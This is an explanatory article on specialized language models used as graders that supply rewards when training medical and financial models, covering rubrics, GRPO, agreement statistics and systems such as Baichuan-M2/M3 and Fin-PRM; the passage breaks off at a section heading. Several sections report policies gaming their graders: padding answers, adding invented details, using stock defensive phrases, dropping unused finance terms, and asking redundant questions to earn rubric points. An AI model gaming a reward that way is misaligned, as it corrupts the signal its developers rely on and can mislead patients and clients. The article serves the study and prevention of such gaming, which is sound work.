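# Specialized Language Models as Graders in Medical and Financial Training

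## How a language model grades work during training

A grader is a language model that scores what another language model has written. Developers use graders to train models on work that no simple rule can mark. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, answers a question, and the grader's score for that answer becomes the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and this training loop repeats with new questions. The grader's score stands in for a clinician's judgment in medicine and for an analyst's or adviser's judgment in finance. The grader can be a general-purpose model or a specialized one, which a developer has adapted to one field by training it on the field's material, connecting it to the field's documents or equipping it with the field's tools.

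Early chat models learned from people, who compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method from the company Anthropic, people still judged which answers were more helpful, but a language model used a written principle to pick the less harmful of two answers. According to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explicit lists of criteria served mainly to evaluate models up to 2023, and only afterwards began to guide their training.

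*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) based the training reward on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging the answer to one task. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of the model being trained against them. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings. GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so some of the gain may come from fitting that grader's particular errors. A parallel experiment in science, which used multiple-choice questions with known answers, showed a 7% gain.

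### Why no rule can check the answer

In mathematics and coding, a few lines of software can assign the reward, because a sum has one correct result and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Medicine rarely allows this. If a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache, a good reply can take hundreds of forms. It should name a suitable painkiller, warn against unsuitable ones and account for any other illnesses the patient has mentioned. A reply can get most of this right and still contain one sentence that puts the patient in hospital. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and sound reasoning among the qualities such an answer needs at once.

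Medical records show what treatment a doctor chose, but *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) explains why they don't work as an answer key for lung cancer treatment. The treatment a patient received reflects the guideline, but also the patient's wishes, which drugs the hospital could get, its own protocols and the physician's experience, so a model that recommends something else may still be right.

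Finance involves more arithmetic than medicine, and software can check a ratio or a total, but most of what a client pays for is not arithmetic. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that professionals wrote for 600 finance tasks, with categories for risk disclosure, handling of uncertainty and whether a reader could audit the reasoning. Even a narrow task can need expert judgment. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment firm Vanguard on models that rephrase a question before searching a document collection. The quality of the rephrasing is a matter of degree, and it depends on regulation and on the institution's own vocabulary.

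A training run can produce too many answers for experts to grade. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), each training step used 120 prompts and drew 8 answers to each, which comes to about 96,000 answers over 100 steps. With 11 or more criteria per answer, the run needs over a million verdicts. For Unell and colleagues, oncologists spent more than 130 hours tracing 121 patients' cases through a treatment guideline, or over an hour per case. Checking one answer against a rubric is a smaller job, but even if it took a physician only ten minutes, 96,000 answers would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Few developers could pay for that much expert time for a single run of a small model.

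The experts also could not grade the answers in advance, because the policy writes them during training, and each new step has to wait for the rewards from the last. A cheap grader removes both obstacles. At the prices Plesner and colleagues report, grading the 96,000 answers would cost about $43 with the open model Gemma 4 26B and close to $13,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 checking one criterion at a time. Experts then need to contribute only once, earlier in the process. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, asked experts to judge and explain roughly 100 examples, then turned the explanations into a rubric that a model could apply for the rest of training.

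### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt and its rubric. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, with some randomness in its word choice so that the answers differ. Plesner and colleagues used 8 answers per prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

The grader then receives the conversation, one answer and one criterion (or a few at a time, to save money) and returns a verdict of "met" or "not met". Under HealthBench's instructions, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them, though the answer need not include every example listed after "such as". *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts these instructions for a Japanese version of the benchmark. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. For these, the grader must report whether the fault is present, so a good answer gets "not met".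 If the grader instead marks the criterion "met" because the answer is good, the answer is penalized for a fault it doesn't have.

Software combines the verdicts into a reward. The HealthBench-style formula is:

reward = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question has three criteria. An answer gains 10 points for recommending paracetamol and 5 for advising the patient to tell the clinic that monitors the warfarin. It loses 8 points for presenting ibuprofen as a safe choice, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The reward is the total divided by 15, the maximum score. An answer of "paracetamol or ibuprofen" with no mention of the clinic gains 10 points and loses 8, so its reward is 2/15 = 0.13. If the grader misses the ibuprofen error, the same answer gets 10/15 = 0.67.

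Whether 0.67 is a good reward depends on what else the policy wrote. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

An older method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The table shows the calculation for four answers to the warfarin question, first with a correct grader and then with one that overlooks the ibuprofen.

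| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Reward, error overlooked | Advantage, error overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: paracetamol, tell the clinic | +10, +5 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B: paracetamol | +10 | 0.67 | +0.40 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| C: paracetamol or ibuprofen | +10, −8 | 0.13 | −1.21 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| D: tell the clinic | +5 | 0.33 | −0.61 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

In the last part of the step, the algorithm updates the policy by making the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change so that the policy doesn't shift abruptly. With the correct grader, training pushes hardest against the dangerous answer C. A grading error on one answer affects the others in the group. Here, one wrong verdict removes the push against C and the small push toward the safe answer B, and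 it more than doubles the push against D, which lacks detail but is harmless.

Because only differences within the group count, some grader faults do no harm. If a grader is too strict by the same amount on all four answers, the mean falls by as much as the rewards and the advantages don't change. The advantages also stay the same under the formula used by Mahmoud and colleagues, which credits an answer with the weight of every error it avoids and divides by the total of all weights, ignoring their signs, to keep the reward between 0 and 1. Answer C then scores 10/23 = 0.43, or 18/23 = 0.78 if the grader misses the error. This gap is smaller than the one between 0.13 and 0.67 under the other formula, but both formulas are straight-line functions of the same points total, and GRPO's subtraction and division remove any difference in level or scale.

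Taking safety out of the sum does matter. Under the summed formula, an answer that meets both positive criteria but still recommends ibuprofen scores 7/15 = 0.47 and beats the harmless answer D. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *ProMedical* that this lets training trade safety for content. In their reward, each safety violation subtracts at least the highest score an answer can reach, so good content cannot make up for a dangerous sentence. This penalty depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, because it does nothing about a violation the grader overlooks, and a false alarm ruins the score of a good answer.

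Errors in the rubric also distort the score. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable behaviour, including staying on the line with the emergency dispatcher. A grader that applied this criterion perfectly would have penalized every answer that gave this advice.

GRPO gives the policy no training signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens often with all-or-nothing rewards. Bansal and colleagues point out that if the policy gets a hard prompt right one time in ten, all eight answers in a group fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The prompts on which the policy most needs to improve are therefore the most likely to provide no signal. In their experiments, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under an all-or-nothing reward, compared with 44% under a blend of rubric scores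 and search results. The experiments used general search questions rather than financial ones, so these figures are a better illustration of the mechanism than a forecast of results in finance.

Another limitation is that every word of an answer gets the same advantage. In answer C, the sound advice on paracetamol becomes less likely along with the bad advice on ibuprofen, and training separates the two only over many groups. A process reward model gives a finer signal because it scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute much of the difficulty of credit assignment to rewards that arrive only at the end.

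### Measuring a grader against an expert

Before relying on a grader for a million verdicts, a developer will want to compare a sample of its verdicts with an expert's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the grader and the expert agree. This measure can be very misleading when one verdict is rare.

Suppose an expert checks 100 criteria, each describing something a good answer should contain, and marks 90 as met and 10 as unmet. The grader identifies 3 of the 10 unmet criteria and wrongly marks 1 of the other 90 as unmet.

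| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 89 | 7 |
| Grader: unmet | 1 | 3 |

The grader agrees with the expert in 92% of cases, but approving everything without reading it would give 90% agreement. The grader accepted 7 of the 10 cases the expert rejected, which are called false passes. It also made one false fail, rejecting a case the expert accepted.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

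kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The expert marks "met" 90% of the time and the grader 96%. If their verdicts were independent, both would mark "met" in 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of cases and "unmet" in 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%, so they would agree 86.8% of the time by chance. Their observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868), or about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level, which is also the score of the grader that marks everything "met".

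Macro F1 makes a similar correction by counting the rare verdict as much as the common one. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which both raters gave it, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the expert did. For "met" this is 178/186 = 0.96, and for "unmet" it is 6/14 = 0.43. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.69.

Pairs of the physicians who checked answers for Hisada and colleagues agreed on only 75.6% of verdicts, far below the 92% in the example. But "met" and "unmet" were about equally common, so less agreement was expected by chance, and the physicians' kappa of 0.51 indicates better agreement than in the example. Because experts differ among themselves, as these physicians did, researchers usually compare a grader's kappa with the kappa between two experts.

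In published results, raw agreement is often well above kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points across 21 graders on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. A grader with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical case with agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

However, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that kappa can fall towards zero when one verdict is very rare, even if the grader handles that verdict well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 criteria are failures, and a grader catches 9 of them but also produces 20 false fails. Most safety teams would be pleased with that grader, but its kappa is only 0.45, barely above that of the grader that missed 7 failures in 10. Kappa also treats a false pass and a false fail as equally bad, and none of these statistics takes account of the weights,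 so overlooking a −8 error counts no more than overlooking a +1 courtesy. For medicine and finance, it seems wise to ask for the false-pass rate as well, ideally on the heavily weighted criteria alone.

When raters give numerical scores rather than verdicts, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters. Suppose an expert scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.45 because it counts the constant two-point gap as disagreement, while the ICC for consistency ignores the gap and is 1. A constant offset cancels out in GRPO, so the consistency version suits training better. The absolute version is more useful when a fixed pass mark decides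 what happens to an answer.

### Training, benchmarks and deployed systems

The same model with the same rubric can grade work during training, score a benchmark or monitor a system already in use. Good results in one role are weak evidence that it will do well in the others.

A benchmark grader marks a fixed set of answers to measure or rank finished models. A consistent bias towards one model's style distorts the results, but single mistakes hardly matter because the final score averages over many verdicts. Plesner and colleagues calculate that reversing one verdict on the hard HealthBench tasks moves a model's score by 0.00085 on average. In training, by contrast, reversing a single verdict moved answer C from 0.13 to 0.67 and changed what the policy learned from that prompt.

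Training also changes the answers that the grader scores. A developer may have validated the grader on the policy's early writing, but each update moves the policy towards whatever received high scores, including features that the grader scored highly by mistake. When the reward rises but the work does not improve, researchers call it reward hacking. To detect it, Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the policy's answers with a separate reference panel of three stronger models from different developers, and never used the panel's scores as rewards. Much published work on rubrics does not test any of this. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research tasks from experts' guidance, validates them for benchmarking but does not study their use as training rewards.

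A monitor has a harder task than a grader used in training, because live questions come with no rubric or reference answer and it must judge each output without alternatives to compare. Unell and colleagues built such a checker for cancer treatment recommendations, though theirs is a small statistical classifier rather than a language model. It uses the consistency of models' answers to estimate whether a recommendation is correct, then accepts or rejects it. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, it rates the correct one higher about 80% of the time. The operator still has to choose a cut-off. A stricter one sends more correct recommendations back to busy oncologists, while a looser one lets more incorrect ones reach the people treating the patient.

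## How graders are adapted to medicine and finance

A training run needs thousands of rubrics, and physicians rarely have time to write that many. Conversations make this harder because what counts as a good reply depends on what the patient has just said. Developers of specialized graders have therefore trained models to write rubrics, connected graders to the medical literature, collected people's comparisons of answers, and reused exam questions that come with experts' explanations.

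### Writing a rubric for each case

The Chinese company Baichuan trained a model to write the rubrics. It used that model to train M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, partly through conversations with simulated patients (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Baichuan-M2*).

Each simulated patient starts from a script, with a complaint and history taken from de-identified medical records. The team adds a personality type and a social background, so that one patient volunteers little and another resists expensive treatment. A language model reads the script and the conversation so far and writes the patient's next reply. At first, small models gave away facts that the doctor hadn't asked about, contradicted the script or ended the conversation at the wrong moment. Larger models played the part better but cost too much to run throughout training, so the team divided the work among three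 components, one to play the character, one to check each reply against the script and one to decide when the conversation is over.

After each exchange, the rubric generator receives part of the conversation and returns weighted criteria for the policy's next reply. To produce training data for the generator, medical experts first chose the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, empathy and ethics. A language model proposed criteria, and the experts picked the ones that suited each case and gave them whole-number weights between −10 and 10. A language model then expanded these examples into a much larger set. Because the experts judged only a limited number of cases themselves, the generator has to generalize from those cases to all the others.

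A separate language model applies the criteria. When all the criteria shared one prompt, this grader often mistook negative criteria for tests of whether the answer was good. The team fixed this by writing one prompt for judging whether an answer is acceptable under a positive criterion and another for judging whether it is unacceptable under a negative one.

The team compared the generator's rubrics with experts' choices on 100 cases and found 92.7% consistency, using GPT-4.1 to judge the matches. This figure may overstate their agreement, because two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same quality. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant woman's insulin from 16 units to 20 to treat her diabetes, and M2 recommends 18. A criterion that rewards 18 units and one that rewards 20 both assess the treatment, so they could count as a match even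 though they would train the policy to recommend different doses. The experts also chose from criteria that a language model had proposed, so the test could not reveal important points the model had missed.

Rubrics also made the policy's answers longer, because it learned to cover everything. To counter this, the team added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 0.2 for 400 tokens and 0.1 for 1,600. An answer gets the bonus only if it has a high rubric score and belongs to a group that already scores well, so the policy can't get it with a short, poor answer.

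M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the benchmark. At the time only GPT-5 scored higher, with 46.2. It is hard to tell how much the grader contributed, because the team also trained M2 on medical texts, 2 million worked examples and questions with checkable answers, and reported no training run without the rubric generator. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so practice with the format may explain some of the gain. In a more independent check, medical experts compared M2 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred M2 in 67% of comparisons for communication, 43% for diagnosis and 34% for safety, where it still led gpt-oss-120B but by a smaller margin.

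### Revising the rubric as the policy learns

A rubric that depends only on the question stays the same however the policy answers. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Baichuan-M3* that the earlier policy had exploited this. Its answers became wordy, used defensive stock phrases or included invented details, and scored well without better reasoning.

For the successor model, M3, the team kept a core rubric based on the question and added criteria based on the policy's own answers. A language model examined high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafted a criterion against each pattern it found. Human experts then checked that the criterion was clear and medically sound. Suppose the policy has learned to end every answer about warfarin with a list of thirty drug interactions, which would satisfy almost any criterion that asks for a warning. A new criterion could deduct points for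 warnings that are irrelevant to the patient. It would be added to the rubric only if the fault was frequent, and removed once the fault had almost disappeared.

This catches only faults that the model or the experts can recognize, so an error that looks like good medicine to both stays in the training signal. Removing an old criterion is also risky, because the policy can return to the old habit without penalty until someone notices and restores the criterion. The team did not compare fixed and evolving rubrics directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown. M3 scored 65.1 on the full HealthBench and M2 scored 60.1, but M3 has 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as M2, and its training differed in several other ways.

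### Checking claims against medical sources

A rubric can require an answer to include a dose, but a grader without access to sources can only rely on its own training to judge whether the dose is right. The Baichuan team found that once a policy met the common criteria, it tried to score more points by adding rarer clinical details, which were more likely to be false. M3's training therefore uses a second grader alongside the rubric.

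A small model first splits each answer into separate claims, such as "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin". Another model keeps searching clinical guidelines and similar sources until it has enough evidence, then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. One training step can produce thousands of claims, too many to look up individually. But different answers to the same question make many of the same claims, so the system stores each verdict and reuses it for claims with the same wording or nearly the same meaning. The stored verdicts eventually covered about 80% of claims.

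Both shortcuts introduce errors. The small model finds only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 would extract from the same answers, and the rest go unchecked. Matching similar claims can also confuse two statements that differ slightly in dosage, so a verdict on a safe dose could be applied to an unsafe one. As a remedy, *Baichuan-M3* groups similar claims and gives more weight to central ones. Neither step involves rechecking the dose, so they seem unlikely to restore the distinction.

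The simplest way to use the labels is to subtract the share of unsupported claims from the reward, but a policy can easily dilute that share. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 10 obvious truths cuts its error rate from 20% to 10%. M3's reward merges claims that repeat each other and weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. The team treats this similarity as a measure of importance. But a trivial fact with a sentence to itself would match that sentence almost perfectly, so padding with varied trivial facts might still work.

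A constant penalty had another drawback, which was that the policy wrote cautious answers and its reasoning suffered. The team made the penalty depend on the rubric score:

reward = rubric score − g × (weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims)

g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50 × (rubric score − 0.85)))

The factor g is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so the policy can learn to cover the medical content before the penalty for false claims takes effect. If a fifth of the claims in each of two answers are false, an answer with a rubric score of 0.95 drops to 0.75, while one with a score of 0.70 loses almost nothing. The better answer's lead therefore shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.05.

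The team did run a controlled comparison for this part of the system. Training with the claim checker reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. On the same test, 2.37% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were refuted and 2.78% were uncertain. The test used a more careful version of the training checker, in which GPT-5 extracted the claims and live searches replaced stored verdicts. This rules out mistakes from the small extractor and the stored verdicts, but not mistakes that the searching model makes in both settings. Even so, the drop of nearly half in refuted claims is the clearest evidence in either Baichuan paper that a specialized grader improved the policy.

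### Training a grader to search

In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to read a whole chain of reasoning and choose what to look up, whereas the claim checker works through a list of separate facts. Given a medical question and another model's worked answer, the grader writes some analysis, sends a query to a search engine and reads the three best matches from about 24 million passages in research abstracts and textbooks. It can repeat these steps as often as necessary before it returns 1 if the reasoning has no errors or 0 if it has at least one.

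In one example, a man with bladder cancer develops ringing in the ears a week after his first chemotherapy. The worked answer attributes the ringing to taxanes, a class of drugs that can damage hearing, and selects the way taxanes act on cells. The grader searches for the side effects of cisplatin, a standard drug for this cancer, and confirms that it damages hearing. Cisplatin acts by cross-linking DNA, so the grader rejects the answer. Most of the answer's statements about drugs are true, but it overlooks which drug the patient had probably received.

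The grader learned to do this through its own reinforcement learning. Each training example had a label for the whole chain of reasoning but not for the separate steps. The grader made several attempts at each example and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format. The team discarded examples on which every attempt earned the same reward, since these provide no training signal. Each round used 20,000 examples, half correct and half incorrect, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

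This approach needs little expert labelling, but it gives the grader no guidance on how to search. A grader that runs an irrelevant search and then guesses correctly gets full reward, and with balanced labels a guess is right half the time. The results also depend on the collection being searched, which may not cover new findings, rare diseases or regional guidelines.

The team tested the grader as a way to choose among finished answers. A model answered each exam question up to 32 times, the grader discarded the answers it judged faulty, and the most common remaining answer became the final one. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

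| Model answering the questions | One answer | Plain majority vote | Majority vote after grading | Gain from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% | 8.9 points |
| AlphaMed-7B (medical) | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the first model's relative improvement of 23.5% from a single answer to the last result. The gain over a plain majority vote, which needs no grader, is smaller and nearly disappears for the stronger models. All three models end close to 76%, which may be about as far as a grader with 8 billion parameters can take them.

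Search itself added little accuracy. In a separate comparison on the same exam, reinforcement learning without search raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. Search also added about one point for AlphaMed. Exam questions mostly cover established knowledge, so search might help more with recent guidelines, but the experiments don't test that. The team also didn't train a policy on the grader's verdicts, so the grader's resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

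### Combining rules with people's preferences

Some medical questions have a reference answer, such as the diagnosis on a patient's record. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Alibaba used reference answers where they existed and trained reward models for questions without one.

For diagnosis, the policy gives its answer in a standard format with International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, and a rule compares them with the reference. Rules are stable and hard to exploit, but they fail when the wording differs, when one diagnosis is a broader form of another, or when the reference list is incomplete. For example, exact text matching would mark "heart attack" wrong if the record said "myocardial infarction". The team added a language model to handle these cases, and the combination improved diagnosis by 3 percentage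 points over rules alone.

General health advice has no code to match, so for accuracy in this area the team built two reward models in sequence. The first is a language model that learned from answers with manually checked scores. It reasons through several candidate answers before scoring them, and the team used its scores to sort the answers into pairs of better and worse. These pairs, together with others that people had labelled, served as training data for a second model, which gives each answer a single number. The second model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

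probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that A is better. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded preferences as well as possible. The finished model works without a rubric or written reasoning, so it takes little compute to run during training, but it gives no explanation that a clinician could check.

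The team then used active learning, which means choosing which examples people should label next. The scoring model graded new answers, annotators relabelled those with wrong or ambiguous scores, and both models learned from the corrections. This directs people's time to the difficult cases, but it can miss answers that receive a confident but wrong score. Nothing marks these as ambiguous, so someone has to find the error another way.

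A separate model scored helpfulness based on annotators' preferences. The policy can exploit such a model by writing longer answers, so the team kept labelling new answers from the policy and updating the model. For style and format, the team used a grader that follows written principles, because people can add a rule as soon as they notice a new way to exploit the grader.

After this training, QuarkMed scored 3.84 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.60 for the general model DeepSeek-R1. It scored 2.40 out of 3 for honesty, against 2.24, but was slightly less comprehensive. These figures describe the whole system, and Li and colleagues don't report how often their reward models agree with clinicians. They acknowledge that the gains were largest where answers were easy to check. Counselling, long-term care and patient education, which make up much of a clinician's work, improved less.

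### Scoring the steps of a consultation

All these graders judge the answer as a whole, which can fail badly in a long consultation. When the Baichuan team rewarded M3 only for the finished conversation, its rubric scores rose, but it also asked more redundant questions, because each extra question gave it another chance to uncover a required fact. Penalizing the whole conversation for repetition reduced the redundancy but made the questioning much less logical.

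The team's solution was to multiply the reward of each exchange by a factor between 0 and 1. An exchange with no fault keeps a factor of 1, while a serious fault such as a repeated question gets about 0.1 and stiff phrasing about 0.9. If an exchange has several faults, only the worst one counts. The advantage is then:

advantage of an exchange = (factor × reward of the conversation − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

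The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards before any penalty. Suppose a conversation earns 0.70 in a group with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Within it, a faultless exchange has an advantage of +1.0, one with stiff phrasing has +0.3, and one with a repeated question has −5.3. Training then strongly discourages the repeated question while still encouraging the rest of the conversation. In the team's comparison, this method reduced repetition and kept the questioning logical, as judged by GPT-5.

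Researchers have also built process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, for medical exam questions. Zhang and colleagues compared their searching grader with two of these models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Med-PRM, which reads a fixed set of retrieved documents before scoring, reached 70.0% on MedQA. MedS³, which uses no documents, reached 64.9%, below the 66.4% of a plain majority vote. Scoring every step therefore doesn't necessarily improve results if the scores are unreliable.

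### A process reward model for finance

In finance, a wrong definition or ratio early in the reasoning can invalidate everything after it, so scoring each step seems useful. In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a grader that scores both the steps and the whole chain of reasoning, which they call the trajectory.

The financial expertise came from CFLUE, a Chinese set of multiple-choice finance questions with expert explanations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and no expert marked the individual steps. The team kept 3,000 solutions to questions that a small model could answer only if it reasoned first. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, extracted financial terms and their definitions from the expert explanations to produce a list of required concepts for each question.

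The team computed three scores for every step. Importance is the share of correct final answers among eight continuations from that step. Quality is a language model's rating of the step's logic and usefulness. Accuracy is the average of two yes-or-no checks, one against the correct answer and the other against the extracted definitions. A step counts as good if the weighted average of the three scores exceeds 0.5.

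The formula used by Zhu and colleagues causes a problem because it gives the most weight to the highest of the three scores. A step that scores 0 for importance, 1 for quality and 0 for accuracy has a plain average of 0.33, but its combined score under the formula is e ÷ (e + 2) = 0.58, so it counts as good. Such an extreme split is probably rare, because the same language model judges both quality and accuracy, but the formula does favour steps that sound right over steps that lead to the right answer.

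At the level of the whole trajectory, the team added a measure of knowledge coverage:

coverage = required concepts mentioned ÷ concepts required

trajectory score = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus 1.5 × coverage

A trajectory counts as good if its score exceeds 1.25. Suppose the question is which of two banks is cheaper relative to its net assets, and the required concepts are price-to-book ratio, book value, market capitalization and goodwill. The table shows three possible solutions.

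| Solution | Concepts mentioned | Coverage | Final answer | Trajectory score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right calculation without using any of the terms | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | Correct | 1.00 | Bad |
| Does the right calculation and uses two of the terms | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | Correct | 1.75 | Good |
| Defines all four terms, then compares only the share prices | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Wrong | 1.50 | Good |

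So the formula can reward naming concepts without using them. A wrong answer passes whenever coverage is above 5/6, and a correct answer fails when coverage is 1/6 or less. A language model decides which concepts count. The model is instructed to check whether the solution used them, so if it applies this strictly, it would give no credit for a bare definition. But the formula doesn't require that strictness, and the team didn't test how often the model applied it.

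The finished grader is a small language model trained to predict these labels. Its input is the question, the steps and the final answer, but not the correct answer. When the team used it to train a policy, the reward weighted the grader's score and a check against the answer key equally. The grader's score is the sum of its average step score and its trajectory score. If both range from 0 to 1, a wrong solution with perfect scores gets a reward of 1.0, while a correct solution with 0.4 for each gets 0.9. The answer key therefore reduces the risk of rewarding empty name-dropping but doesn't remove it.

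A purely rule-based reward checks only the result, so terminology can't influence it. The financial model Fin-o1 learned from rule-based rewards, and Zhu and colleagues included a simple version in their comparison that gave 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other. Such a rule takes almost no compute, but it gives full credit to a lucky guess and treats a solution with one slip at the end the same as one that was wrong from the start.

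The policy trained with Fin-PRM reached 70.5% on CFLUE and 62.8% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The team reports a gain of 3.3 percentage points over the rule-based reward. A process reward model for mathematics did worse than Fin-PRM and the rule-based reward on CFLUE, and the policy trained with it got worse late in training.

Fin-PRM also helped select training examples. Training a model on the 1,000 solutions it ranked highest raised the model's CFLUE score from 45.3% to 58.2%, while random selection lowered the score to 43.8%. Selection by the mathematics graders came close to Fin-PRM's result, with 56.5% for the grader of similar size and 57.1% for one about ten times larger. In choosing the best of 16 answers, Fin-PRM beat a majority vote by 5.1 points, while the smaller mathematics grader did worse than the vote.

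Financial training seems to have helped, but how much depends heavily on how the grader is used. Most of the evidence also comes from the exam that supplied Fin-PRM's training data. Every question on that exam has a correct option, unlike a client's question about how to invest a pension.

### The routes compared

| Route | Source of expertise | Main cost | Does the grader see a reference answer? | Main weakness |
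|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rubrics | Experts select and weight criteria for sample cases | Expert time at the start, then a verdict on every criterion | No | The policy can learn what a fixed rubric rewards |
| Evolving rubrics | Experts approve new criteria during training | Repeated expert review | No | Faults that look like good medicine go unnoticed |
| Claim checking | Clinical guidelines and similar sources | Thousands of claims per training step, most of them answered from stored verdicts | No, it sees retrieved sources | It misses some claims and can confuse similar doses |
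| Searching grader | Research abstracts, textbooks and labelled solutions | Several searches per answer | No, but its training used correct labels | Search added about one point, and nobody has tested the grader as a training reward |
| Rules plus a language model | Recorded diagnoses and other known answers | Preparing reliable reference answers | Yes | It covers only questions with a definite answer |
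| Reward models based on preferences | People's scores, comparisons and corrections | Relabelling throughout training, with cheap scoring | No | Confident errors can escape relabelling |
| Financial process reward model | Experts' explanations of exam questions | Eight continuations per step to create the labels, then cheap scoring | No, but the labels depend on one | It can reward terms that the reasoning never uses |
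| Rule-based reward | Answer key | Almost nothing per answer | Yes | It ignores the quality of the reasoning |

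## Whether a specialized grader beats a general one

Most graders in medicine are general-purpose models with a medical prompt. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies from January 2020 to January 2026 that used a language model as a grader. Of these, 43 used a grader with no medical specialization, and 36 used a model from OpenAI's GPT family. Only 6 used an adapted grader, and that count includes general models prompted to act as a medical expert. Only 3 of the 49 studies used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so most of the evidence on specialized graders comes from studies of evaluation or from papers too recent for the review.

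The comparisons are also hard to interpret because a specialized grader usually differs from a general one in several ways at once. It tends to be smaller, since few developers can afford to adapt a very large model. It may have had extra training on medical text, which should add knowledge, and it may have been trained to grade by imitating the verdicts of an expert or a stronger model. Any of these differences could explain why it performs better or worse, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

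### A small medical grader against GPT-4.1

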